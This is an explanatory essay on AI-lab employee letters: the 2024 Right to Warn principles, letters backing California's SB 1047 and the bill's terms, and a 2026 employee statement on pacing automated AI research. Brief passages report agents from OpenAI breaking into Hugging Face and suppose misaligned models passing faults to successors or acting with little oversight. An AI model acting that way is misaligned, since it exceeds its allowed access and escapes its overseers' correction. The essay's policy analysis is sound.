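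**A culture of open criticism.** Employees could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Mowshowitz thought this and the two preceding principles should be "entirely uncontroversial", though he wished the signers luck in getting it. Saunders considers the request quite radical. He gives the example of a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. He thinks an employee should be free to repeat that outside the company, because it wouldn't help anybody copy the technology. Employees might also be free to share the minutes of a tense launch meeting for the same reason, and many executives would object to their release as strongly as to the loss of a trade secret.

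Apart from the ban on non-disparagement agreements, the principles cover only "current and former employees". Outside contractors do much of the testing of frontier models, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* noted that they too lacked whistleblower protection and had often signed nondisclosure agreements. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill of that name could also leave contracted evaluators unprotected.

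### When an employee could go public

The last principle works as a sequence of questions:

1. Can the employee make the point with public facts and opinions? If so, she can publish it immediately.
2. If she needs confidential information, does an adequate reporting process exist? If not, she can go to the public, but should reveal nothing unnecessary.
3. If an adequate process exists, she must use it first.
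4. Has the process failed? If so, she can go to the public, again revealing as little as possible, and the company must not retaliate.

In the earlier example, managers released a model capable of crippling cyberattacks, with safeguards that an engineer thought were weak. Suppose her company has adopted all four principles. Because her evidence is confidential, she can't go to a newspaper first. On March 1 she sends an anonymous report to every board member, a federal agency and an independent testing organisation. Company policy allows 30 days for a reply, the period Saunders uses in his own example.

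If the company withdraws the model on March 20, she has no reason to go further. If March 31 passes without a response, the process has failed, and she can tell a reporter that the model is capable of serious attacks and has weak safeguards. She should withhold the prompts and the attack code, since they would help an attacker and her warning doesn't depend on them.

The demands are harder to apply if the engineer finds the company's reply unconvincing. The company might write on March 20 that it has tested the safeguards again and found them adequate, and the independent organisation might agree. The signers never defined what would count as a failure of the process. Saunders wrote that if the other processes are "fair and responsive", nobody should need the public option, which suggests that the engineer should accept the outcome and keep the secret. But he also wanted companies not to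 punish employees who go public claiming that the process has failed, so an employee who was sincere but wrong about that would apparently be protected. The signers also didn't include an exception for emergencies, so even if she expected an attack within a week, she would still have to wait for the company's reply.

Even a company that kept its promise could not protect her completely, because it can't bind prosecutors. Someone who wrongfully discloses trade secrets can face criminal charges as well as a lawsuit, according to LawAI. If the model had worked out classified nuclear information, she could also face penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act.

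The signers considered a process adequate if it was anonymous and reached the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024, and Anthropic had one for concerns about compliance with its safety policy, but these were for reporting to the company and didn't meet that test. The signers' exception for companies without an adequate process therefore applied immediately in June 2024. Until such a process existed, they wrote, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". "Retain" is an odd word, because their contracts had given them no freedom to report confidential concerns to the public.

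### Thirteen signers, six of them unnamed

| Employer and status in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

Every anonymous signer came from OpenAI, and nobody then working there signed by name. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI was not doing well on open criticism, though he noted that the signers were a small fraction of its past and present staff. Two of the anonymous signers had already left OpenAI and could no longer be fired, but they may have worried about selling their equity, friends still at the company or finding their next job.

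Nanda, the only current employee to sign by name, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and that he signed partly to show the letter was not only about OpenAI. His signature supports the general case for a right to warn but is not evidence that either company was hiding anything.

Anonymity removes most of what makes an insider worth hearing. We don't know whether the six anonymous signers worked on safety tests or on the company's website, how senior they were, whether the four current employees shared a team, or whether any of them had a grudge. Nobody can ask them follow-up questions or compare their later conduct with what they signed. Readers also have to take the organisers' word that these people exist, although Lessig reportedly represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees, which matches the number of signers from the company.

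This loss is tolerable for most of the letter, because readers can assess an argument about contracts and incentives without knowing who makes it. The missing names even slightly support the claim that some signers "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", since they show that the fear was real, though not that it was justified. An anonymous claim about a particular model would need more support. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists, often with more specific detail about company operations. A journalist who knows a source's identity can check the person's job and ask for documents, which readers of an open letter can't do.

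### The dispute over confidential information

Achiam accepted that some form of whistleblower protection had to exist. He objected that the signers were asking companies to let safety staff use their own judgement, with "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", when a frontier lab's confidential information can itself be dangerous. He would have been content with a narrower letter about discussing risk without confidential material.

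He also predicted a loss of trust inside the labs. Safety staff learn about problems because colleagues invite them to meetings and speak frankly, and he expected product teams to stop inviting people who might later take a dispute to the press. In a post quoted by TIME, he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation" of trust. If he was right, a rule meant to reveal more about risk could leave safety staff, who are best placed to notice it, less informed.

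The signers asked for less than "carte blanche". They limited the protection to concerns about risk, required employees to use an adequate process first where one existed, and asked them not to release confidential information unnecessarily. The phrase is more accurate for a company without such a process, where the employee alone would judge what the public needed to know. Mowshowitz reports that Saunders and Ziegler defended the arrangement as a way to get a proper procedure created and used. A company could avoid public disclosure by building a channel that employees trusted.

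Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had not signed the letter, disputed Achiam's prediction about meetings. She wrote that colleagues had brought her into discussions of launches to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop a release, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience suggests that product teams can tolerate someone who objects internally, but it doesn't show that they would tolerate someone who might later speak to a reporter.

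Hilton began his defence with the promises companies make to the public. He called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for testing models for severe risks, well drafted and thorough, but said the teams carrying it out might not get enough time to do the work properly. They could then tell only the company that had rushed them, and outsiders would see only the published plan. This is the signers' best answer to Achiam, because the trust he wanted to preserve among colleagues doesn't show the public whether a company keeps its promises. TIME similarly observed that Achiam's argument depended partly on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly.

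Mowshowitz agreed with the signers on most points but thought the last principle went too far. He did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate, and he expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He distinguished between firing an employee, taking her equity and suing her, and thought it reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. Otherwise he preferred to keep confidentiality rules and rely on people to break them and accept the consequences when the danger was grave enough. The threat of punishment would discourage frivolous leaks, but it would also discourage an engineer with a mortgage and a good but uncertain case. Few people have shown Kokotajlo's willingness to risk most of their family's wealth, and he took that risk without revealing a secret.

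The disagreement continued after the letter. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published after OpenAI had released its whistleblowing policy, still considered executives right to fear that staff might release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. LawAI suggests a compromise in which the law protects employees who report serious danger to a government office that can keep the information secure, even if the reports contain trade secrets. In his Senate testimony that September, Saunders asked for "a clear point of contact" and legal protection for employees who used it. The engineer could have gone to such an office on March 1, but if it had ignored her, she would have been no freer to tell the public.

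## The two letters asking California to enact SB 1047

SB 1047 would have let the engineer in the earlier example take her test results to California's attorney general, and would have barred her employer from punishing her for it. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Most of the bill dealt with what a company had to do before training or releasing an extremely expensive AI model. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote their letter of support on August 22, six days before the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, passed the bill. The larger group published its statement on September 9, the day the bill went to Governor Newsom, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex.

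### What the bill required

The bill's main duties applied to developers of "covered models". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text, initially defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The bill would therefore not have covered a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations if falling prices had brought the cost down to $80 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change both operation thresholds.

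The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which asked Newsom to veto the bill on behalf of a coalition of business groups, objected that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger. A cheaper, more efficient model could do the same harm without falling under the bill. The criticism is fair, though a threshold based on capability would have required testing every model to find out whether the law applied to it.

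The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
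- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The Chamber told Newsom that the definition was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends fraudulent messages. A campaign could qualify only if it did damage on the scale of the other harms.

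Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use, and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

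Before releasing the model, the company would have to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not release the model or use it internally, except for training and testing. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident such as the theft of a model's weights.

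The attorney general could sue over violations, but the largest fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the $150 million model, the caps would be $15 million and $45 million. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that August amendments had removed the attorney general's power to sue for negligence before a catastrophe. A company that ignored its own protocol without causing such harm or an imminent threat might therefore have faced only a court order to comply.

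The whistleblower section addressed the legal gap that the Right to Warn signers had complained about. The bill barred developers from using contracts to stop employees from giving information to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against employees who did so. Employees needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was violating the bill's safety requirements, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The model didn't have to be a "covered model" under the bill. Contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed these risks counted as employees, so the bill also protected outside testers, whom the Right to Warn letter had mostly left out.

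The engineer could have gone to the attorney general on the first day, without telling her managers. But if the worst attack she could reasonably foresee would do $50 million in damage and kill nobody, she would have needed evidence that her company was violating the safety requirements. The bill would also have required developers to run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who used it, and send reports to uninvolved directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly report might come too late for a model due for release the following week.

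### What changed after June

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, opened with three paragraphs of the Right to Warn letter. The analysis covered a version of the bill that differed from the final text in several ways.

| Subject | June 2024 version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
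| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | A nine-member board, with an existing state agency issuing regulations |
| Protocol | Copy to the Frontier Model Division | Redacted copy published and sent to the attorney general |
| Audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Yearly independent audit, from 2026 |
| Adapted models | Covered above a number of operations | Covered only if they also cost more than $10 million |
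| Basis for the largest fines | Cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Cost of the computing power used to train it |
| Protected reports | Violations of the bill | Violations of the bill, and dangerous models even where no law is broken |

"Reasonable assurance" is close to a promise about how a model will turn out, while "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which courts apply by looking at what the company did. The final text required courts to consider, among other things, whether a company's protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. In September the Chamber still objected to "unrealistic guarantees", a phrase that described the June bill better than the one Newsom was considering. Most of the changes made the bill easier on companies, but the earlier audits and the wider whistleblower protection did not.

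### The August letter on trust and disclosure

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated August 21. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied a day later, though the copy of their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) on the bill sponsors' website is dated August 23.

They began by saying they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop powerful systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They listed several charges against it, including the exit contracts and an allegedly premature release of GPT-4 in India. They conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but said this was only because "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built".

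That explanation would fit almost any safety record short of a disaster, so we can't judge it by the lack of a catastrophe. Small failures are still some evidence. A company that skips a required check on a fairly harmless model because a launch date is close may do the same with a dangerous one. It may instead become more careful as the danger grows, and the letter gives little reason to rule that out. The charges are a reasonable argument for outside checks on OpenAI, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a model that could kill people.

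*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* argued for a law, rather than just better management at one company, because the public "needs accurate information, not just voluntary disclosures from companies". The Right to Warn letter had argued much the same. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* said SB 1047 would require published protocols, protect people who warned the attorney general, and create "a possibility for consequences" if a company misled the public and this led to harm or an imminent threat.

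Their summary was accurate, and it indicates how limited the bill was. The public would have seen redacted versions of the protocol and the audit report. The company would have reported the outcome of its risk assessment to the attorney general in its yearly statement, but the bill did not require it to publish its detailed test results. Readers of the audit could have learned whether the company was following its plan, but perhaps not what its testers had found. Even so, the bill would have given the public much more information than any law did in 2024.

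### OpenAI's objections and the replies to them

Jason Kwon, the executive who signed OpenAI's separation letter, also signed its letter against the bill. In it, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing and releasing frontier systems safely. Wiener responded that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Wiener was nearly right, because although Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the new board, his objection was that a state would be in charge of them.

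Kwon argued that biological, nuclear and similar risks are national security matters, and that federal agencies have the technical knowledge and resources to manage them. He warned of a "patchwork of state laws" and said that states competing for the few available specialists would spread that expertise too thinly. As evidence that the federal government was acting, he cited President Biden's executive order on AI, several international agreements and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported.

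Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that the federal efforts did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Kwon's own descriptions of the three bills support this point. One gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI research resources, and the third was about education and training. Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote that Congress had said it was unwilling to pass meaningful regulation, and that any law it did pass could override California's. SB 1047 provided that it would not apply where federal law preempted it.

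They had the better argument about what existed in August 2024 and whether California could wait. But they didn't address Kwon's point about expertise, which is the strongest in his letter. A state attorney general's office has no obvious way to judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen is dangerous. The bill reserved a board seat for a weapons expert and required developers to consider federal guidance, but neither provision would have given the state a laboratory or access to classified information. The patchwork Kwon feared has also partly appeared. New York enacted a frontier AI law in December 2025, three months after California enacted SB 53, although New York's governor insisted on amendments that made the two laws more similar.

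**Companies leaving California.** OpenAI quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. Kwon added that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. According to Local News Matters, Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. More than 130 startup founders and the startup investor Y Combinator wrote in a letter that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

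Saunders and Kokotajlo called the fear of an exodus "contrived". They wrote that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, so a company would gain nothing by moving its headquarters to Texas. This is a good answer to the threat of relocation, and nothing in Kwon's letter rebuts it. But it doesn't answer Lofgren's other worry, because a company might avoid the law by withholding a model from California. Few companies would do that lightly, since it would mean giving up customers in the country's most populous state.

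They also pointed out that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left Europe. This was a weaker argument in August 2024, because the act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until a year later. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI exaggerates when it lobbies than that regulation costs little.

Kwon presented the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other labs had made to the White House in 2023 as part of a federal system that was already working. Saunders and Kokotajlo cited the same commitments as a reason to support the bill. They wrote that developers had "already largely agreed" to its requirements, and that the main difference was that the public could now hold developers to them. Senator Wiener's office similarly said the bill "codifies commitments" the largest companies had made.

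A duty to test its models would have added little burden if OpenAI intended to test them anyway, but the bill also brought yearly audits, signed statements, deadlines for reporting incidents and fines based on the cost of training. A company can intend to keep a promise and still not want a court to decide whether it took reasonable care. The reply therefore holds for testing and safeguards, but it understates how much the legal consequences would have added to the burden. It does refute the suggestion that voluntary commitments made a law unnecessary, because nobody could enforce those commitments.

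The two men also accused Altman of inconsistency. He had asked Congress for regulation and had once written that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", yet his company opposed a bill that the two men considered extremely light. The word "all" makes his written statement hard to reconcile with that opposition. His testimony is easier to reconcile, since a person can consistently ask for federal rules and oppose state ones. Readers can't tell from the two letters whether OpenAI sincerely preferred federal rules or simply wanted to delay regulation.

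**The comparison with Anthropic.** Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted OpenAI's "scare tactics" with the conduct of Anthropic, which had asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial and "presents a feasible compliance burden". The Letter Two's *AI Economy How California Will Regulate AI* (2024) described Anthropic's position as more reserved. Amodei had written that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but some aspects still seemed "concerning or ambiguous" to Anthropic, and the company did not formally endorse the bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo left out those reservations, though they did say they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested. Anthropic's judgement that the burden was feasible is useful evidence against OpenAI's warning about innovation, because Anthropic expected to have to comply with the bill too.

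Neither of the employees' letters answered in detail the business coalition's complaint about modified models. The Chamber worried that a third party could train a published model on weapons data and leave the original developer liable for the resulting harm. It compared this to blaming an engine maker for a dangerous car someone else built. The comparison overstates the liability, since the final text required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled. But the developer still had to plan for dangerous modifications, and it can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. For a sufficiently capable model, reasonable care might have meant never publishing the weights.

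### The September statement

The September signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill listed both as critical harms. The signers also claimed that companies could feasibly test for such dangers and "implement reasonable safeguards". They did not argue with OpenAI.

This claim bears on the coalition's objection that the bill required the impossible. The Chamber asked whether a developer could ever reasonably go ahead with a model if it "cannot totally eliminate the possibility" of a critical harm. The signers' use of the word "reasonable" implied that companies should look for the danger and take sensible precautions, but did not have to reduce the risk to zero. The bill's final text required much the same with its standard of reasonable care.

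Still, it is easier to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. If testers ask a model to break into a simulated power company and it succeeds, they know it has that ability, but a model that fails might succeed next month with a better prompt or an additional tool. The signers claimed only that testing was feasible, and the statement did not defend the bill's audits, fines or thresholds in detail.

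Besides Hinton and Leike, Axios named Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, among the signers. He is a little unusual, because most employees who sign such letters are researchers or engineers. As a company lawyer, he had presumably thought about what complying with the bill would involve.

The counts of at least 113 and around 120 signers are compatible, because the first is only a minimum. By September 29 the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Most likely, some sources counted an early or incomplete list and others rounded, or some people signed late. "More than 110" is a safe figure for September 9.

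The number of signers who contradicted their own employer matters more than the exact total. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, lists OpenAI, Meta and Google as opponents and xAI as a supporter. A breakdown attributed to the San Francisco Standard's September 9 report lists 37 signers from the three opponents, with 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Neither Axios nor the sponsors divided the list by employer, so these figures are less certain than the total.

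If they are right, roughly a third of the signers publicly disagreed with their employer. Their signatures are stronger evidence than those of xAI employees, whose employer agreed with them, or of former staff, who had less to lose. Three months earlier, no current OpenAI employee had signed the Right to Warn letter by name. But 37 people are a tiny fraction of the three companies' staff, and those who agreed with their employer had no comparable letter to sign. The list shows that some informed people inside these companies thought the bill workable, but not that most of their colleagues did.

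### Warning officials and warning the public

The Right to Warn letter had defended disclosure to the public as a last resort. Eleven weeks later, two of its signers praised SB 1047 for "only protecting disclosures to government officials", and called this part of "a careful balance" that respected intellectual property. They also cited the earlier letter as saying that whistleblowers must feel protected when they "warn officials". The letter had said this, but it had also asked for protection for whistleblowers who warned other people, including the public.

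The two positions are partly compatible. The Right to Warn letter asked companies for promises, and a company could have promised more than the law required. The signers had always wanted a regulator to receive reports, and SB 1047 would have provided one. An employee who can reach a competent official also has less reason to go to the press.

But SB 1047 would not have protected an employee who called a reporter after the attorney general ignored her complaint. The attorney general could have published the complaint, with confidential and dangerous details removed, if he thought this served the public interest, but that would have left the decision to the same official who had ignored her.

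Saunders and Kokotajlo described the restriction as a strength when they could have called it a compromise worth accepting. They gave up more of their earlier position than necessary, perhaps because they were writing to politicians who had heard a great deal about trade secrets. The restriction may have made the whistleblower section harder to attack. Kwon's letter did not mention it, and The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about it in their lengthy letters to lawmakers.

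## The 2026 statement by more than a thousand serving employees

OpenAI opposed a bill in August 2024 that some of its own staff supported, but it endorsed the employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", when it came out on July 28, 2026. Axios reported that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. The signers appealed to the federal government, which OpenAI had argued in 2024 should handle such questions.

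### A request for the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* warns that automating AI research, which leading AI companies believe they could be close to doing, might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It argues that society may then need more time for security measures and oversight, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signers therefore want the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

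The signers don't ask any company to pause. They also don't name a date, a level of capability that should trigger a slowdown, or an official who would order one. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause".

Some signatories seem to want a slowdown, or something close to it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Both could sign because the statement calls only for preparation.

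The signers did not define the tools, but rivals who agreed to slow down would need at least a way to measure progress and detect cheating. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start by making companies more open about what they are training and how they use it internally. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites research showing that a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough detail. An inspector could presumably rerun a sample of a company's computations and compare the results with what it had declared. Governments would still have to agree on who sends the inspector and what happens if the numbers don't match.

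The request begins "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which Mowshowitz took as a pitch to the White House. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting some frontier models, according to Nolan, and Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. But controls on release don't necessarily slow research, because a company can keep a model private and use it to build the next one. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities out of independent view.

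### Automated AI research

An AI researcher thinks of a change to a model or its training, writes the code, runs an experiment, studies the results and decides what to try next. In automated AI research, AI systems do these steps themselves.

Automating part of a project speeds it up much less than automating all of it. Suppose writing code takes half the time of a project, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The project still takes 55 percent as long as before, because people do the rest at their old speed. If AI did every step ten times faster, the project would take 10 percent as long. Each new model could then also speed up work on its successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. But experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and a shortage of computing power could keep the process slow. The signers accept that the size of the speedup is hard to predict.

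A few of them described how far automation had already gone in their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. This had "significantly increased our rate of progress", and he wasn't sure how high it would go. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote code by hand a year earlier but now writes none, and instead gives Claude high-level instructions for running experiments. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years testing the capabilities of AI models, called the recent pace "a shock".

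These comments are more useful than a bare signature because the writers describe their daily work. The comments are good evidence that AI already does much of the research work at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that progress will run out of control, which even Joseph treats as uncertain.

The signers fear the speed partly because it would leave less time to find a model's faults. Nolan reports that a central concern is recursive self-improvement combined with misalignment, where a system's goals or behaviour differ from what people intended. A misaligned model that helps to train its successor might pass the problem on, and the successor could be helping to train another model before anyone noticed. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks, and will eventually meet problems that take longer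 to solve. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, made such worries harder to dismiss.

### Who signed, and how many did not

The list grew from 1,134 names on the first day to more than 1,200 on the second, and later reached the 1,324 that Willison recorded. In September, Fortune (2026) still put the total at "more than 1,300", so most signatories probably signed in the first week.

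Dario Amodei of Anthropic seems to be the only chief executive of a leading lab who signed. Other signatories include Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Joshua Achiam, who had attacked the Right to Warn letter for damaging trust inside the labs, also signed. He was unsure what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive".

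The list also includes a recruiter, a network engineer and a content producer. They may have good reasons to worry, but their signatures add little to what we know about the models. One signer appears only as "Roon", the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee who says the organisers preferred it to the real name on the form.

None of the companies' official headcounts accompanies the statement, so estimates of the share who signed depend on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces a calculation that Andrew Trask made on the first evening:

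| Company | Staff according to LinkedIn | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

Together that is 1,095 people out of 26,259, or about 4 percent. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which may explain why his figures are slightly higher than those in Akrolsmir's copy of the list. A bigger problem is that the 1.9 percent figure for Google DeepMind includes signers who work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, so the true share is lower. But LinkedIn's totals include salespeople and administrators, and the share among researchers may well be higher. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people had signed.

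Even if all 1,324 later signers worked at these three companies, they would make up only about 5 percent of the staff. The other 95 percent did not necessarily oppose the statement. Some may not have heard about it in time, and others may dislike petitions or have found the text too weak.

### What a signature shows

| Letter | Signers | Highest-ranking signers | Likely cost of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
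| Right to Warn letter | 13 | Researchers, most of them former employees | Equity, future work and, for current staff, their jobs |
| August letter | 2 | Two former OpenAI employees | Open conflict with a former employer |
| September statement | About 113 to 120 | Jan Leike of Anthropic and xAI's head of legal | Public disagreement with an employer, for perhaps a third of signers |
| 2026 statement | 1,134, later 1,324 | Amodei and several chief scientists | Low at OpenAI and Anthropic, less clear at Google and Meta |

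The letters with the most signers were generally the safest to sign. A signature is evidence of danger only to the extent that the signer would have held back if the danger were small. Kokotajlo had already risked most of his family's wealth to be free to criticise OpenAI, so few people could doubt that he meant it. Signing in 2026 was less risky for an Anthropic engineer, who was agreeing with the company's chief executive.

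A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that automated AI research poses a serious risk, and then learns that more than 1,000 employees have signed a warning. Assume that if the risk is serious, there was an 80 percent chance that so many would sign.

- **Signing is costly.** If the risk were low, there would be only a 10 percent chance of so many signatures. They are eight times as likely if the risk is serious, so the odds rise to 8 to 4, and the reader should now put the risk at 67 percent.
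- **Signing is cheap.** If the risk were low, there would still be a 60 percent chance of so many signatures. They are only a third more likely if the risk is serious, so the reader should move from 20 percent to just 25.

The percentages are invented, but the 2026 statement is closer to the case where signing carries little risk than any of the 2024 letters. Its signers talk to each other and follow the same news, so they are not a thousand independent witnesses. The Right to Warn signers were taking a real risk, but thirteen worried people could probably be found at almost any large company, so their letter is poor evidence of what their colleagues thought.

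The risk of signing in 2026 also varied between companies. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that wide access to superintelligence was itself a safeguard, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The 62 people from Meta who signed on the first day therefore had less reason than Anthropic's 533 to think that signing would please their employer. Commenting publicly takes more nerve than adding a name to a long list, and Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

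Anonymity weakens the 2026 statement less than it weakened the 2024 Right to Warn letter. Without anonymous signers, the 2026 statement would still have had 867 names on the first day, while the 2024 letter would have had seven, none of them then working at OpenAI. It is a little surprising that 267 people hid their names in 2026 when so many of their managers had signed. They may have been more worried about strangers online or future employers than about being fired.

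Pachocki and Joseph know much more than a junior engineer about how quickly their companies' research is moving, but senior staff usually own more equity and help decide what the company tells the public, which counts against their statements as evidence.

Even if nobody risked anything by signing, the number and rank of the signers help employees learn what people at other labs would consider. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. An OpenAI researcher who privately favours a slowdown may assume that people at Google would never accept one. After seeing almost 200 names from Google, the researcher knows that some would at least consider it, and people at Google can see that OpenAI's staff know this too.

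### The critics and their answers

Lauren Deason of Meta signed the statement but wrote that "much more clarity" was needed about what pacing would mean. The Center for American Progress also noted that the statement left the mechanisms undefined. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of AI escaping human control, went through the text clause by clause. He thought that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity, and that "To realize AI's potential" implied AI was basically good and needed a bit of care. He wanted the signers to ask for an option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control.

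Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was better, but expected the word "stop" to lose a lot of signatures. He is probably right, since several signers said in their comments that they were unsure whether a slowdown would be wise. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred careful planning to improvising in a crisis. The vague wording made a broad list of signers possible, but readers can't tell from a signature how much danger that person sees.

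The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found that the most common complaint was to ask why people who wanted AI to slow down didn't just stop working on it. Vie McCoy of OpenAI answered that the labs can't create a coordinated slowdown on their own. That is a good reply about an industry-wide slowdown, because a lab that stopped alone would leave its rivals free to continue, but it doesn't explain why the labs couldn't start preparing for one themselves. The AI Daily Brief pointed out that people this senior could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

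The policy analyst Adam Thierer objected to two leading labs asking the government to seek limits on the whole sector. Such limits could protect companies already ahead. Some signers shared the concern. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought that many plans for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands, but that a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse.

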